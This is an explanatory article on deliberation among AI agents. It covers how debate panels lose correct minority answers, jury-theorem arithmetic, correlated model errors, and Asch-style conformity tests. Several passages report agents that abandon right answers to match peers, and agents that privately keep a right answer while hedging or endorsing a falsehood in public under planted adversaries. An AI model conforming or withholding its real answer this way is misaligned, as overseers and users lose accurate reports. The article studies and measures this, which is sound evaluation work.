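# Preserving correct minority views in deliberation among AI agents

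## What is lost when a correct minority gives way

In multi-agent debate, several language models answer the same question, read what the others wrote and answer again, and then a vote decides the final answer. The usual argument for the method is that the models will catch one another's mistakes. Developers use it to answer exam-style questions, grade the output of other models, check code and forecast risks. But when only a few models start with the right answer, discussion can lead them to abandon it, so that none has it by the end.

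A minority can be correct only on a question that has a right answer, such as whether a program works. On a question of value, such as a moral dilemma, a change of stance shows that one model influenced another, but not whether either was mistaken. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) therefore does not count such changes as gains or losses in correctness.

### Seven agents and a faulty function

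Suppose a company asks seven agents whether a short function correctly computes the median of a list. The function has a bug. For a list of even length, it should average the two middle numbers, but it rounds the average down, so it gives the median of 1 and 2 as 1 instead of 1.5. Each agent is an instance of a language model that has its own prompt and responds in text. The seven agents form a panel, a group that answers the same question and produces one joint decision.

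In the blind round, each agent answers without seeing the others' answers. Five agents pass the function and two report the rounding error, so a majority vote at this point would pass the function five to two. In the first debate round, each agent receives the other six verdicts, with reasons, and answers again. One of the two objectors switches, remarking that most reviewers found the function sound. The other objector, now alone, switches in a second debate round, and the panel passes the function seven to zero.

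Both switches are harmful revisions, which are changes from a right answer to a wrong one. If one of the five had read the objection, tried the function on 1 and 2, and changed its verdict, that would have been a beneficial revision. Two beneficial revisions would have reversed the result of the vote.

The panel was wrong both before and after the discussion, so a tally of final decisions shows no change. But the two dissenters gave way, changing the vote from 5–2 to 7–0, so the vote no longer gives an engineer a reason to look at the function again.

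In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven providers judged 600 candidate programs, first blind and then over three debate rounds. Full test suites determined which verdicts were correct. On the 291 programs for which every model gave a readable verdict in every round, the blind majority was wrong on 24, and at least one model dissented in 16 of those cases. After the three debate rounds, the majority was wrong on 22, and all seven models agreed on each wrong verdict. One model that had caught a bug changed its verdict and wrote, "The majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

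Peer pressure doesn't explain all of this. When Shu asked the models to reconsider without seeing their peers' answers, unanimity still rose by about four fifths as much as it did in the full debate. Conformity is only the change toward others' answers beyond what asking again would produce. The peers' influence showed mainly in the direction of the changes. Excluding ties, 96.3% of the verdicts that flipped in the first debate round moved toward the majority the models were shown.

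In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three different models debate questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions and ended unanimous and wrong on 469 of them, or 23.9%. The share ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law. These counts include questions that no model initially answered correctly, so they are an upper limit on how often a correct minority gave way. Batra and colleagues looked at panels of three copies of one model that started split two to one and ended unanimous. Depending on the model, 73% to 83% of these panels settled on the initial majority's answer.

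Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, found that harmful revisions outnumbered beneficial ones in panels built from three small models from 2023 and 2024, and that an agent was most likely to drop a right answer when no other agent shared it. But giving way is far from automatic. In the logic puzzles of *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents in the minority were more likely to keep a right answer than to correct a wrong one.

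### Outvoted, persuaded or silent

The majority had outvoted the two objectors in the blind round, before any agent read another's answer. A majority can outvote a minority without influencing it. The two could have repeated their objection in every round and still lost by five to two. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports many such outcomes. After two debate rounds among three models from different companies, 686 of 1,754 questions were still split two to one, and the lone model was right in about a quarter of those splits. When a correct minority holds out, its answer and reasons stay on the record, and a better rule for the final decision could select that answer.

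Once the agents holding the correct view switch, that chance is gone, and the transcript doesn't show whether an agent would now give the wrong answer to anyone who asks or only to the panel. Researchers test this by sending the agent the question and the discussion in a separate call whose reply no other agent receives. If the agent gives the majority's answer there too, the change is called internalization. If it gives a different answer in private, it is withholding, as many of Solomon Asch's human subjects did in the 1950s.

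Agents can change their private answers much more than their public statements show. *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds and asked each agent privately for its answer after every round. In some runs, one or three of the agents were plants instructed to argue for a particular false answer. Without plants, 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended up giving that answer in private. One plant raised the figure to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. With three plants, ordinary agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it openly in only 19.7%. A count of public switches can therefore miss most of the private ones. These results are weak evidence of how often an honest majority converts a correct minority, because the plants were themselves a minority and repeated a falsehood round after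 round.

In the same experiment, agents that still gave the true answer in private openly rejected the false claim in just 61.9% of their turns. In the remaining turns they mostly hedged or talked about something else, and they endorsed the claim in only 2.3% of turns. Withholding in the strict sense was therefore rare in this experiment, but a correct answer is of little use to the rest of the panel if the agent holding it does not defend it.

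Other set-ups produce far more conformity. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), experimenters gave 16 of 20 agents a private view opposed to a group norm, and 64% to 94% of these dissenters publicly went along with the norm across eight models. An assigned opinion about a norm is easier to give up than a worked-out answer, which may explain part of the difference. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) found that conformity tended to rise in four of six models when the vote was public. Persuasion alone would not produce this effect, since an argument is equally good whether or not others see the vote. *Phantom Consensus* (2026) found, in nine models, that ambiguous public comments could lead agents to abandon reliable private judgments and settle on an outcome the group had not privately supported. When those agents reported what they thought the group's private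 view was, they could also be wrong.

Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for traces of a model's earlier answer after it gave in to its peers. They used questions with an unstated middle step. For example, to name the capital of the country that contains the Sagrada Familia, a model must first identify Spain, then Madrid. Scripted peers then unanimously gave an answer such as Rome, and nobody mentioned Spain. At the moment the model gave in, they decoded its internal activations into words and checked whether the middle step ranked among the top 100. In three of four models, the middle step appeared there more often than an unrelated control, by 85, 22 and 24 percentage points. In the fourth, the gap was 3 points. When the model's own earlier answer was hidden, the gap appeared in all four models, at 25 to 43 points.

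Ni and Zou claim only that the agents that gave in still represented a premise, not that they still believed the answer it supports. A model can work out "Spain" from the question alone while answering "Rome", and these agents also represented the middle step behind their peers' answer. The finding is consistent with agents privately disagreeing and withholding their answer, but it doesn't prove that they did. Only asking an agent privately shows what it would answer.

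The distinction matters because a remedy for one loss may not help with another. For example, a secret ballot cannot recover a correct answer from an agent that no longer believes it.

| How the right answer is lost | What its holders answer afterwards | Steps that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Outvoting | Right in public, right in private | Judging what a majority is worth; deciding when the minority answer should win |
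| Internalization | Wrong in public, wrong in private | Deciding whether agents should talk; collecting blind answers first; putting every agent's evidence in front of the panel |
| Withholding | Wrong in public, right in private | Hiding names; inviting dissent |

### The price of protecting a minority

Most minorities are wrong. In the two-to-one splits that He and colleagues collected, the lone model was right 175 times and wrong 511 times. Always siding with it would have lowered accuracy over all 1,754 questions by 19.16 percentage points.

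Any safeguard therefore needs two numbers. Its rescue rate, s, is the share of wrong majorities that it corrects, and its break rate, b, is the share of right majorities that it spoils. If a share w of majorities is wrong, the safeguard gains w·s and loses (1 − w)·b, so that

change in accuracy = w·s − (1 − w)·b.

If a panel's majority is wrong on 20% of questions (w = 0.2) and a safeguard corrects 30% of those errors (s = 0.3), the safeguard corrects 60 of the 200 wrong answers in 1,000 questions. If it also makes 5% of the 800 right answers wrong, it adds 40 errors, and accuracy rises by 2 percentage points. If it makes 10% of them wrong, it adds 80 errors, and accuracy falls by 2 points. The break-even rate is w·s/(1 − w), which is 7.5% here. This rate is lower for a more accurate panel. With w = 0.1 and the same s, it is 3.3%.

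A safeguard can rescue many correct minorities and still lower overall accuracy by overturning correct majorities. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read the debate logs and ruled on each two-to-one split. It rescued 70 of the 175 correct minorities (40%), but it also overturned 94 of the 511 correct majorities (18%), more than the roughly 14% at which the losses would have cancelled out the rescues. Accuracy over all questions fell by 1.37 points.

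Majority voting was wrong on 25.7% of the questions. Even a perfect judge of the splits would have recovered only 10.0 of those 25.7 percentage points, because there was no correct minority to side with in the other errors.

We can count the effects of debate in the same way, since it also corrects some majorities and spoils others. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, give an example with three copies of GLM-4.6 on 200 exam questions. The blind majority was wrong on 48 questions, and debate corrected 5 of them. It was right on the other 152, and debate spoiled 6. Debate reversed eleven results in total, but accuracy only fell from 76.0% to 75.5%.

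Li and colleagues then tried the simplest protection, ignoring the debate and keeping the blind majority's answer. Over 6,525 debates among openly available models, this would have preserved 251 correct majority answers but lost 804 corrections of wrong ones, lowering accuracy by 8.48 points. The rule would be worthwhile only for someone who considered losing a right answer at least 3.2 times as bad as missing a correction. Such preferences can be reasonable (passing faulty code may do far more harm than rejecting sound code), but the formula weighs both errors equally, so anyone who holds them has to add the weights.

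The formula counts only decisions, so its result doesn't change when a five-to-two vote becomes seven to nil. The damage shows up later, in how often the next safeguard corrects a wrong decision. Shu replaced one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of the tests, trying this for each of the seven models in turn. On the blind votes, 8 of 2,037 replacements changed the panel's decision, all from wrong to right, though they involved only two programs. On the votes from each of the three debate rounds, the same replacement changed no decisions, because hardly any were still close enough for one vote to matter.

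## Working out how far a majority can be trusted

Five of the seven reviewers approved the faulty median function in the blind round. The confidence such a vote deserves depends on how often each reviewer is right and how often reviewers are wrong together. A developer can estimate both before any agent reads another's answer.

### Voters who err independently

The basic result is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same probability p of being right, that p is greater than one half, and that the votes are independent, meaning that one voter being right doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, among groups of odd size, larger ones are more reliable than smaller ones, and the probability that the majority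 is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

For n voters, that probability adds up the chances of every winning number h of right votes:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^(n − h), summed over all h greater than n/2,

where C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h voters out of n. Take nine voters who are each right 70% of the time. The chance that exactly five are right is 126 × 0.7^5 × 0.3^4, or 17%. Adding the chances for six, seven, eight and nine gives about 90%. Three such voters reach 78%, and seven reach 87%.

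By the same arithmetic, if a group's members are usually wrong, their majority is right less often than a single member. If each of the nine is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 27% of the time, and adding more voters would lower that figure further.

### What a particular split is worth

These figures average over every vote the group might cast. Once the votes are in, the margin gives a better estimate of how likely the majority is to be right. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) work out the case of 14 independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when they split eight to six.

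To see where such a number comes from, suppose that h voters chose one option and k chose the other. If the majority is right, h voters were right and k were wrong, which has probability C(n, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^k. If the majority is wrong, the probability of the same vote is C(n, h) · (1 − p)^h · p^k. Dividing one by the other leaves

odds that the majority is right = (p / (1 − p))^(h − k),

provided the two options were equally likely before the vote. For a five-to-two vote at p = 0.7, the margin is three and the odds are (0.7/0.3)^3, or 12.7 to 1. That is a probability of about 93%.

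Suppose three independent voters, each right with probability p, split two to one. One vote on each side cancels out, leaving a margin of one, so the majority is only as reliable as a single voter. It is right with probability p, and the lone voter is right with probability 1 − p. At p = 0.7, the lone voter is right in 30% of such splits. The lone models in *Minority Sentinel* were right slightly less often than that.

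*On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) points out that Condorcet's formula leaves out how likely each option was to be correct before the vote. The vote multiplies those prior odds. If nine in ten of the functions that reach the panel are faulty, the odds that a given one is sound start at 1 to 9. A five-to-two vote to pass raises them to 12.7 to 9, a probability of 59%.

The formula uses the margin of the vote but not the size of the group, which leads to an odd result. A jury of 1,000 that splits 507 to 493 has a margin of 14, so its verdict is more trustworthy than a unanimous one from a jury of 12. This holds only if p, the chance that a juror is right, is known and the same in both juries. In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson assume no knowledge of p and estimate it from the vote, so the size of the jury matters as well as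 the margin. This fits common sense, since a near-even split among 1,000 people suggests that each is barely more reliable than a coin toss.

For code review, a more troublesome assumption is that voters recognize a sound function as reliably as they catch a faulty one. List shows that without this symmetry, the probability that the majority is right no longer depends on the margin alone. Suppose that reviewers pass 90% of sound functions but catch only 60% of faulty ones. A vote to pass is then 2.25 times as likely on a sound function as on a faulty one (0.9/0.4), while a vote to fail is six times as likely on a faulty function as on a sound one (0.6/0.1). If the function was equally likely to be sound or faulty before the vote, five votes to pass and two to fail give odds of 2.25^5/6^2, or 1.6 to 1, that it is sound, which is a probability of 62%. The same vote would give 93% if the reviewers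 were right 70% of the time on both kinds of function, even though such reviewers are right less often on average. A vote of six to three has the same margin, but the function is then more likely faulty than sound. An objection from agents that seldom raise false alarms therefore deserves more weight than a vote to pass.

### Votes that share a cause

A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their votes statistically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to assume that it does. Jurors who never speak to each other have still heard the same witnesses, and a lying witness misleads all of them at once. Shared concepts, shared methods and a noisy room can also affect all their votes. Agents in a blind round receive the same prompt, and their models probably learned from much of the same text.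 If many published median functions contain the same rounding error, all seven reviewers may have learned to read it as normal.

This limits how much adding voters can improve a majority's accuracy. In one version of the theorem described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, voters are right more often than not overall, but on some questions the shared evidence misleads most of them. A huge group then gets the answer right when the evidence points toward the truth, and half the time when it points neither way. When the evidence is misleading, adding voters makes the wrong verdict more certain.

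In 1992 Krishna Ladha showed that a very large group can have correlated voters and still reach the right answer, provided the average correlation between them is small enough. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2016) extends this result to other voting rules. Because the average is taken over all pairs of voters, a married couple who always vote alike barely change it in an electorate of thousands. The result is less reassuring for a panel of language models, where nearly every pair may be correlated.

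The cost of correlation follows from how much the share of right votes varies from question to question. With k independent voters, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/k. It shrinks as k grows, so the share settles near p and stays above one half. A correlation of ρ between each pair of votes multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. The panel's share of right votes is then as variable as that of a smaller, independent panel with

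effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Seven voters with a correlation of ρ = 0.2 are equivalent to about 3.2 independent voters. As the number of voters grows, this effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation a panel of any size is equivalent to at most five independent voters.

### Many copies of one model

Developers often fill a panel with repeated samples of the same model. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) treats each sample as a draw from the model's distribution of answers to a question. For any single question the draws are independent, so as the panel grows, the vote converges on the model's most common answer, whether it is right or wrong. If the model passes the buggy median function 60% of the time and objects 40%, a majority of nine copies passes it with probability 73% and a majority of 101 copies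 with probability 98%, so either panel is less likely to report the bug than a single copy.

The correlation between copies comes entirely from differences between questions. If a copy is right with probability p_q on question q, and with probability p on average, then

ρ = variance of p_q across questions / (p(1 − p)).

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the remaining quarter, which mislead it. It is right 70% of the time overall, like the voters above, but ρ is 0.57. A majority vote of nine copies is right 75% of the time, compared with 90% for nine independent voters, and a thousand copies would do no better. On the misleading quarter, the few copies that dissent have the right answer.

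The size of the majority also becomes a much weaker sign of whether it is right. The table gives the probability that a majority among seven agents is right when it votes to pass a function, assuming that sound and faulty functions are equally common. The last column also assumes that the misleading questions are equally common among sound and faulty functions.

| Vote to pass | Independent, right 70% of the time | Independent, pass 90% of sound functions and catch 60% of faulty ones | Copies of one model, misled on a quarter of questions |
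|---|---|---|---|
| 7–0 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 75% |
| 6–1 | 98.6% | 96% | 75% |
| 5–2 | 93% | 62% | 75% |
| 4–3 | 70% | 11% | 70% |

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested their account on 13 openly available models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 agents. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 agents was right on 54.4% of the problems. When the agents answered directly, voting improved accuracy by almost none of that difference, and the account predicted the accuracy of the votes to within half a percentage point on average. The models were small, and the prompts asked for the answer before any reasoning. Other researchers have found larger gains from voting when models reason before they answer. Such gains are possible whenever a model's most common answer is right more often than a single sampled answer.

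### Nine judges, about two votes

Different models may differ in their most common answer, so a panel of them could do better than a panel of copies of one model. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much better with a panel of nine models from seven families: two each from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each model judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The models did not see one another's answers.

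The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. At that correlation, the formula makes nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five judges already gave 1.96, so the last four together added about a fifth of a vote.

Kohli then estimated how accurate the panel would have been if its members had erred independently. For each judge, Kohli recorded how often it mistook one label for another, separately for sentence pairs on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. A simulation used these rates to draw each judge's vote independently of the others. The simulated panel was about 94% accurate, while the real panel reached 72.0%, barely above its best member's 71.8%.

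Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it appeared. All nine gave the same label to 319 pairs, and that label was right for 90.9% of them, compared with about 99.98% if the judges had been independent. When at least one judge dissented, the majority was right 63.1% of the time.

The panel gave 280 wrong verdicts. In 51 of them no judge had the right label, but in the other 229 at least one did. Correlated errors made the majorities against these correct minorities larger and more frequent than independent errors would have.

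"Right" here means agreeing with the majority of 100 people who labeled the same pair. When those people were divided, both readings may be defensible, and nine models that preferred the less popular one would be counted as making the same error. On the pairs that every judge missed, more than half of the wrong labels were "contradiction", which the human majority chose for only 16.5% of pairs. The models may apply that word more broadly than people do.

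This can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed. Kohli also ran them on RewardBench, a test with fixed answers in which a judge picks the better of two responses, and they had 1.99 effective votes. Accuracy was much higher there (92.7%), so the shortfall from the prediction for independent judges was 6.8 points instead of 22. A panel can have few effective votes and still be right most of the time if its members are good.

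Changing the prompt wording, label order or sampling randomness barely affected the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered accuracy to 69.2%.

One way to try to improve on a plain majority is to weight the votes. Kohli tested giving more weight to more accurate judges, and also tested Dawid–Skene, an older statistical method that infers each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement. Across four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted if the judges' errors were independent. A third method, which gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on another dataset. On three of the four datasets, the best single judge beat both the plain majority and the first two weighting methods.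 A developer can identify that judge only by testing all nine on questions with known answers.

### The same wrong answer

When a question has more than two options, voters who err independently tend to spread out over the wrong answers. Suppose an exam has ten options per question, each voter is right 70% of the time, and wrong answers fall evenly on the other nine options. If two voters agree and a third differs, the two are right about 94% of the time, compared with 70% when there are only two options. This effect is much of the reason plurality voting is appealing for exam questions.

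In practice, wrong answers don't scatter nearly that much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from a public leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

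Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after controlling for company and size. Faulty questions may explain part of this. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing an error, and such questions make up a larger share of a strong model's recorded errors. But the pattern gives little reason to hope that better models will err more independently.

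In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 four-option questions to 15 models, some released as late as 2026. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions. Four models did better than the majority, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

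The 15 models were right 75% of the time on average, so the vote was still clearly better than a model picked at random. Fifteen independent voters with that accuracy would have reached about 98% even with two options. Unequal ability also matters, since the weakest models were right on only 58% of the questions and their votes counted as much as those of the strongest.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 models guessing independently among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time. Manrique and colleagues therefore overstate how much knowledge there was to recover when they conclude that the group "knows" the answer but no unsupervised rule can recover it. The models were far from guessing, and on most questions many of them were right. But when a single weak model picks the right option against 14 others, it may have done so by luck.

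The vote was still wrong on about 48 questions, and at least one model had chosen the right option on all but five of them. Most of the wrong blind majorities in Shu's code reviews also had a dissenter. Correct minorities are common enough to be worth looking for, but knowing that they exist isn't enough to decide which minority to believe.

### Mixing models from different makers

Kohli's panel mixed models from different companies, the obvious remedy if shared training causes shared mistakes. It gained something over copies of one model that always give the same answer, which are worth one vote however many there are. Most of that gain seems to come from using different models, and little from using different makers.

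In Kohli's panel, the correlation between two models' errors was about 0.05 higher when the models came from the same family. Nine judges would be worth 2.0 independent votes if every pair correlated at the same-family level (0.436), and 2.2 if every pair correlated at the cross-family level (0.389). The three most correlated pairs were all between models from different companies, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family left seven judges worth 1.93 votes, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

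Kim and colleagues found a similarly small effect. Coming from the same company raised the rate at which two models gave the same wrong answer by 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and 7 on the other. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed, though neither company has announced any link between them. A developer who chose those two for variety would have gained little independence between their votes.

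The Colombian models likewise grouped by ability more than by maker, and Claude Opus 4.5's answers matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's more closely than Claude Sonnet 4.5's did. This is weaker evidence, because the comparison counted agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones. Two models that are both right 90% of the time will often agree even if their mistakes have nothing in common.

Mixing models has a larger effect on questions with no correct answer. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) ran 120 simulated deliberations on child welfare and housing policy. Seven agents, each told to judge by particular values, such as security or efficiency, read a debate and ranked three policies. In some runs one small model played all seven roles, and in others seven different small models played one each. Sela's index of how strongly first choices clustered on a single policy fell from 70.9% with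 one model to 46.1% with seven in the child welfare runs, and from 46.0% to 22.9% in the housing runs.

The extra disagreement changed the outcome in only one of the two cases. The same child welfare policy won all 25 of the single-model runs and 32 of the 35 mixed ones. In the housing case, public housing won 23 of the 25 single-model runs but only 12 of the 35 mixed ones, where rent control won 15.

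None of this measures accuracy, since the policies had no correct ranking. Some of the new variety may also have been noise. Another model rated how well each agent's reasoning fitted its assigned values, and some of the small models scored much lower than others. A coin flip is uncorrelated with every member of a panel, so adding one would lower the average correlation without adding any information. A useful new member has to err on different questions from the existing members while being right about as often as they are.

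The mixed teams that Fortuna and Bertalanič tested beat their average member but not their strongest on questions with a right answer. They did better on rough numerical estimates, where one model's guess may be too high and another's too low. A team of five models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, made better estimates than any of its members.

### Measuring a panel before relying on it

A developer cannot reliably predict a model's errors from who made it, so they have to be measured. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes became stable at around 200 questions. A developer can repeat the estimate by running the blind round on that many questions with known answers, marking each vote right or wrong, computing the correlation for every pair of agents and putting the average into the formula. Kohli advises caution when the result is below half the number of agents. For the nine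 judges, it was well below half on all four datasets.

Too few splits are a cruder warning that agents may share mistakes. Seven independent agents, each right 70% of the time on every question, would be unanimous on only about 8% of two-option questions. If a real panel of that accuracy is unanimous on half of them, either the questions vary a great deal in difficulty or the agents share their mistakes. Sasahara and colleagues call the shortfall in dissent that remains after adjusting for difficulty and unequal ability a "dissent deficit". Some dissent is normal even among accurate, independent advisers. If 20 of them are each right 90% of the time, at least two end up on each side in 61% of votes.

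A developer can also skip the odds formula and use the same test questions to count how often majorities of each size were right. This requires no assumption of independence, but the test questions need to resemble the real ones, including the misleading kind, and there need to be enough of them for each majority size. The simplest version separates unanimous verdicts from all others. On Kohli's sentence pairs, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time and the others 63.1%.

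## Testing whether agents abandon right answers under a majority

Once agents read one another's answers, some change their votes, so counts from blind votes no longer apply. A developer can use the same test questions to measure how readily each agent changes its vote. The method comes from social psychology.

### Asch and the lines

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment from the early 1950s that the psychologist Solomon Asch presented to subjects as a test of eyesight. Each subject joined a group whose other members all secretly worked for Asch. Everyone looked at a target line and three comparison lines and said aloud which comparison line matched the target. On most trials, Asch's helpers all named the same wrong line before the subject answered.

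Subjects repeated the wrong answer on about a third of these trials. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) puts the rate at 32%, while *The power of social influence* (2023) gives 36.8% for 123 subjects and an average of 25% over 44 later replications. About three quarters of the subjects did so at least once, but *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) notes that roughly 68% of the answers were independent.

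When Asch had one helper give the right answer, the rate of wrong answers fell from about 32% to 5.5%.

In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people go along with a group. Under informational influence, people treat the others' answers as evidence about the truth. Under normative influence, they yield to social pressure, regardless of which answer they think is right.

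Informational influence can be reasonable. A reviewer contradicted by four independent and equally reliable colleagues should normally switch, but it is a mistake to give four copies of one model the same weight.

### Scripted peers for a language model

To run Asch's test on a language model, an experimenter first has the model answer a question alone, then asks it again with scripted answers from peers added to the prompt. Scripting the answers lets the experimenter choose how many peers there are, whether they agree and whether they are right.

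*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) introduced BenchForm, an early systematic version of this test. It has 3,299 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Eleven models answered them alone and also after six scripted peers had all given either the right answer or the same wrong one.

With six wrong peers, Qwen2-7B lost 95.3% of the answers it had got right alone. Llama3-8B lost 61.1%, GPT-4o 24.4% and Llama3.1-405B 10.0%.

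The peers' record also mattered. When the peers had been right on five earlier questions before agreeing on a wrong answer, the share of right answers GPT-4o gave up rose to 37.9%. Weng and colleagues also tried the reverse, with peers who had been wrong on the earlier questions and then agreed on the right answer. Llama3.1-405B then gave up 43.2% of its right answers, apparently because it had learned to avoid whatever the peers chose.

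BenchForm's "conformity rate" counts every right answer that turns wrong, including those that would have changed without any peers. Some BenchForm questions, such as which film most resembles four others, also have debatable answers.

Tests should compare a model's answers rather than rely on its explanation for switching, which may omit the group's influence. When Weng and colleagues questioned two models about answers that had followed the group, Llama3-70B's replies acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2-72B's did so in only 7 of 260.

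### Six peers, right or wrong

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compares harmful and beneficial revisions in one experiment. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, saw the answers of six named peers without reasons, and answered again. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

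When all six agreed on a wrong answer, the share of initially right answers that were changed to wrong ones rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six agreed on the right answer, the share of initially wrong answers that were corrected rose from 32.7% to 51.5%. Results varied widely between models.

| Model | Right answers lost, split peers | Right answers lost, six wrong peers | Wrong answers corrected, split peers | Wrong answers corrected, six right peers |
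|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Qwen2.5-7B adopted almost any answer its peers gave unanimously, while Gemma-2-9B adopted few. Mistral-7B lost half its right answers even when its peers were split. Agreement among the peers raised Mistral's beneficial revisions by 15.5 points and its harmful ones by only 9.6.

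Qu and colleagues warn that the two rates come from different questions. A model can lose a right answer only on questions it first got right and gain one only on questions it first got wrong, which are probably harder. The peers also gave no reasons that might have helped the model see its mistake.

The choice of baseline also exaggerates the difference. In the split condition, which served as the baseline, the right answer had three supporters and each wrong answer had one, so the group already leaned toward the right answer. This would tend to lower the baseline for harmful revisions and raise it for beneficial ones. Measured from that baseline, harm exceeds benefit by 28.5 points, but the final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, are only 11.4 points apart.

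Another of their counts includes only questions a model first got wrong, which avoids the problem of difficulty. On these questions, the models followed a wrong consensus about as readily as a right one. They switched to the peers' answer 56.8% of the time when six peers agreed on a wrong answer, and 52.7% of the time when six agreed on the right one. Both figures include runs in which one peer had a title such as "team leader".

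### Asking again without peers

Models change some answers regardless of what their peers think. In Qu's experiment, the four models changed 25.3% of their answers even when all six peers said only that they were unsure. Llama and Mistral each changed about 44%.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how agents change their answers with and without input from peers. Five GPT-4o agents first answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions without seeing one another's answers. The experiment continued with 1,040 of the questions on which they disagreed, giving 5,200 first answers. Each agent then answered again in three separate calls, all starting from the same first answer. In the control call it reconsidered alone, in another it saw the other agents' answers, and in the third it also saw their reasons.

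The agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they merely reconsidered, 46.9% when they saw the other agents' answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasons. Most of these changes therefore can't be attributed to the other agents.

Hao and colleagues count a change as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing its peers' responses. Of the 3,277 answers that agents kept when reconsidering alone, 960 (29.3%) met this test. Of these, 295 went from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

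The 29.3% may still include some random changes, since an agent that kept its answer once might have dropped it on a second try. It also covers only questions that divided the panel, on which the agents were probably less certain than usual.

The wording of the control prompt also affects how often agents change their answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. A developer who used the first wording for the control and the second for the debate would mistake the effect of the wording for peer influence.

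This baseline differs widely between two newer models. On MMLU-Pro questions where their own panels disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers on reconsideration, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer answers, 47.8%, when it saw its peers' answers. Without the control, that 47.8% would look like strong conformity, but the peers may have made the model steadier. By the stricter count, DeepSeek followed a peer on about 22% of its stable answers, and Qwen on 39%.

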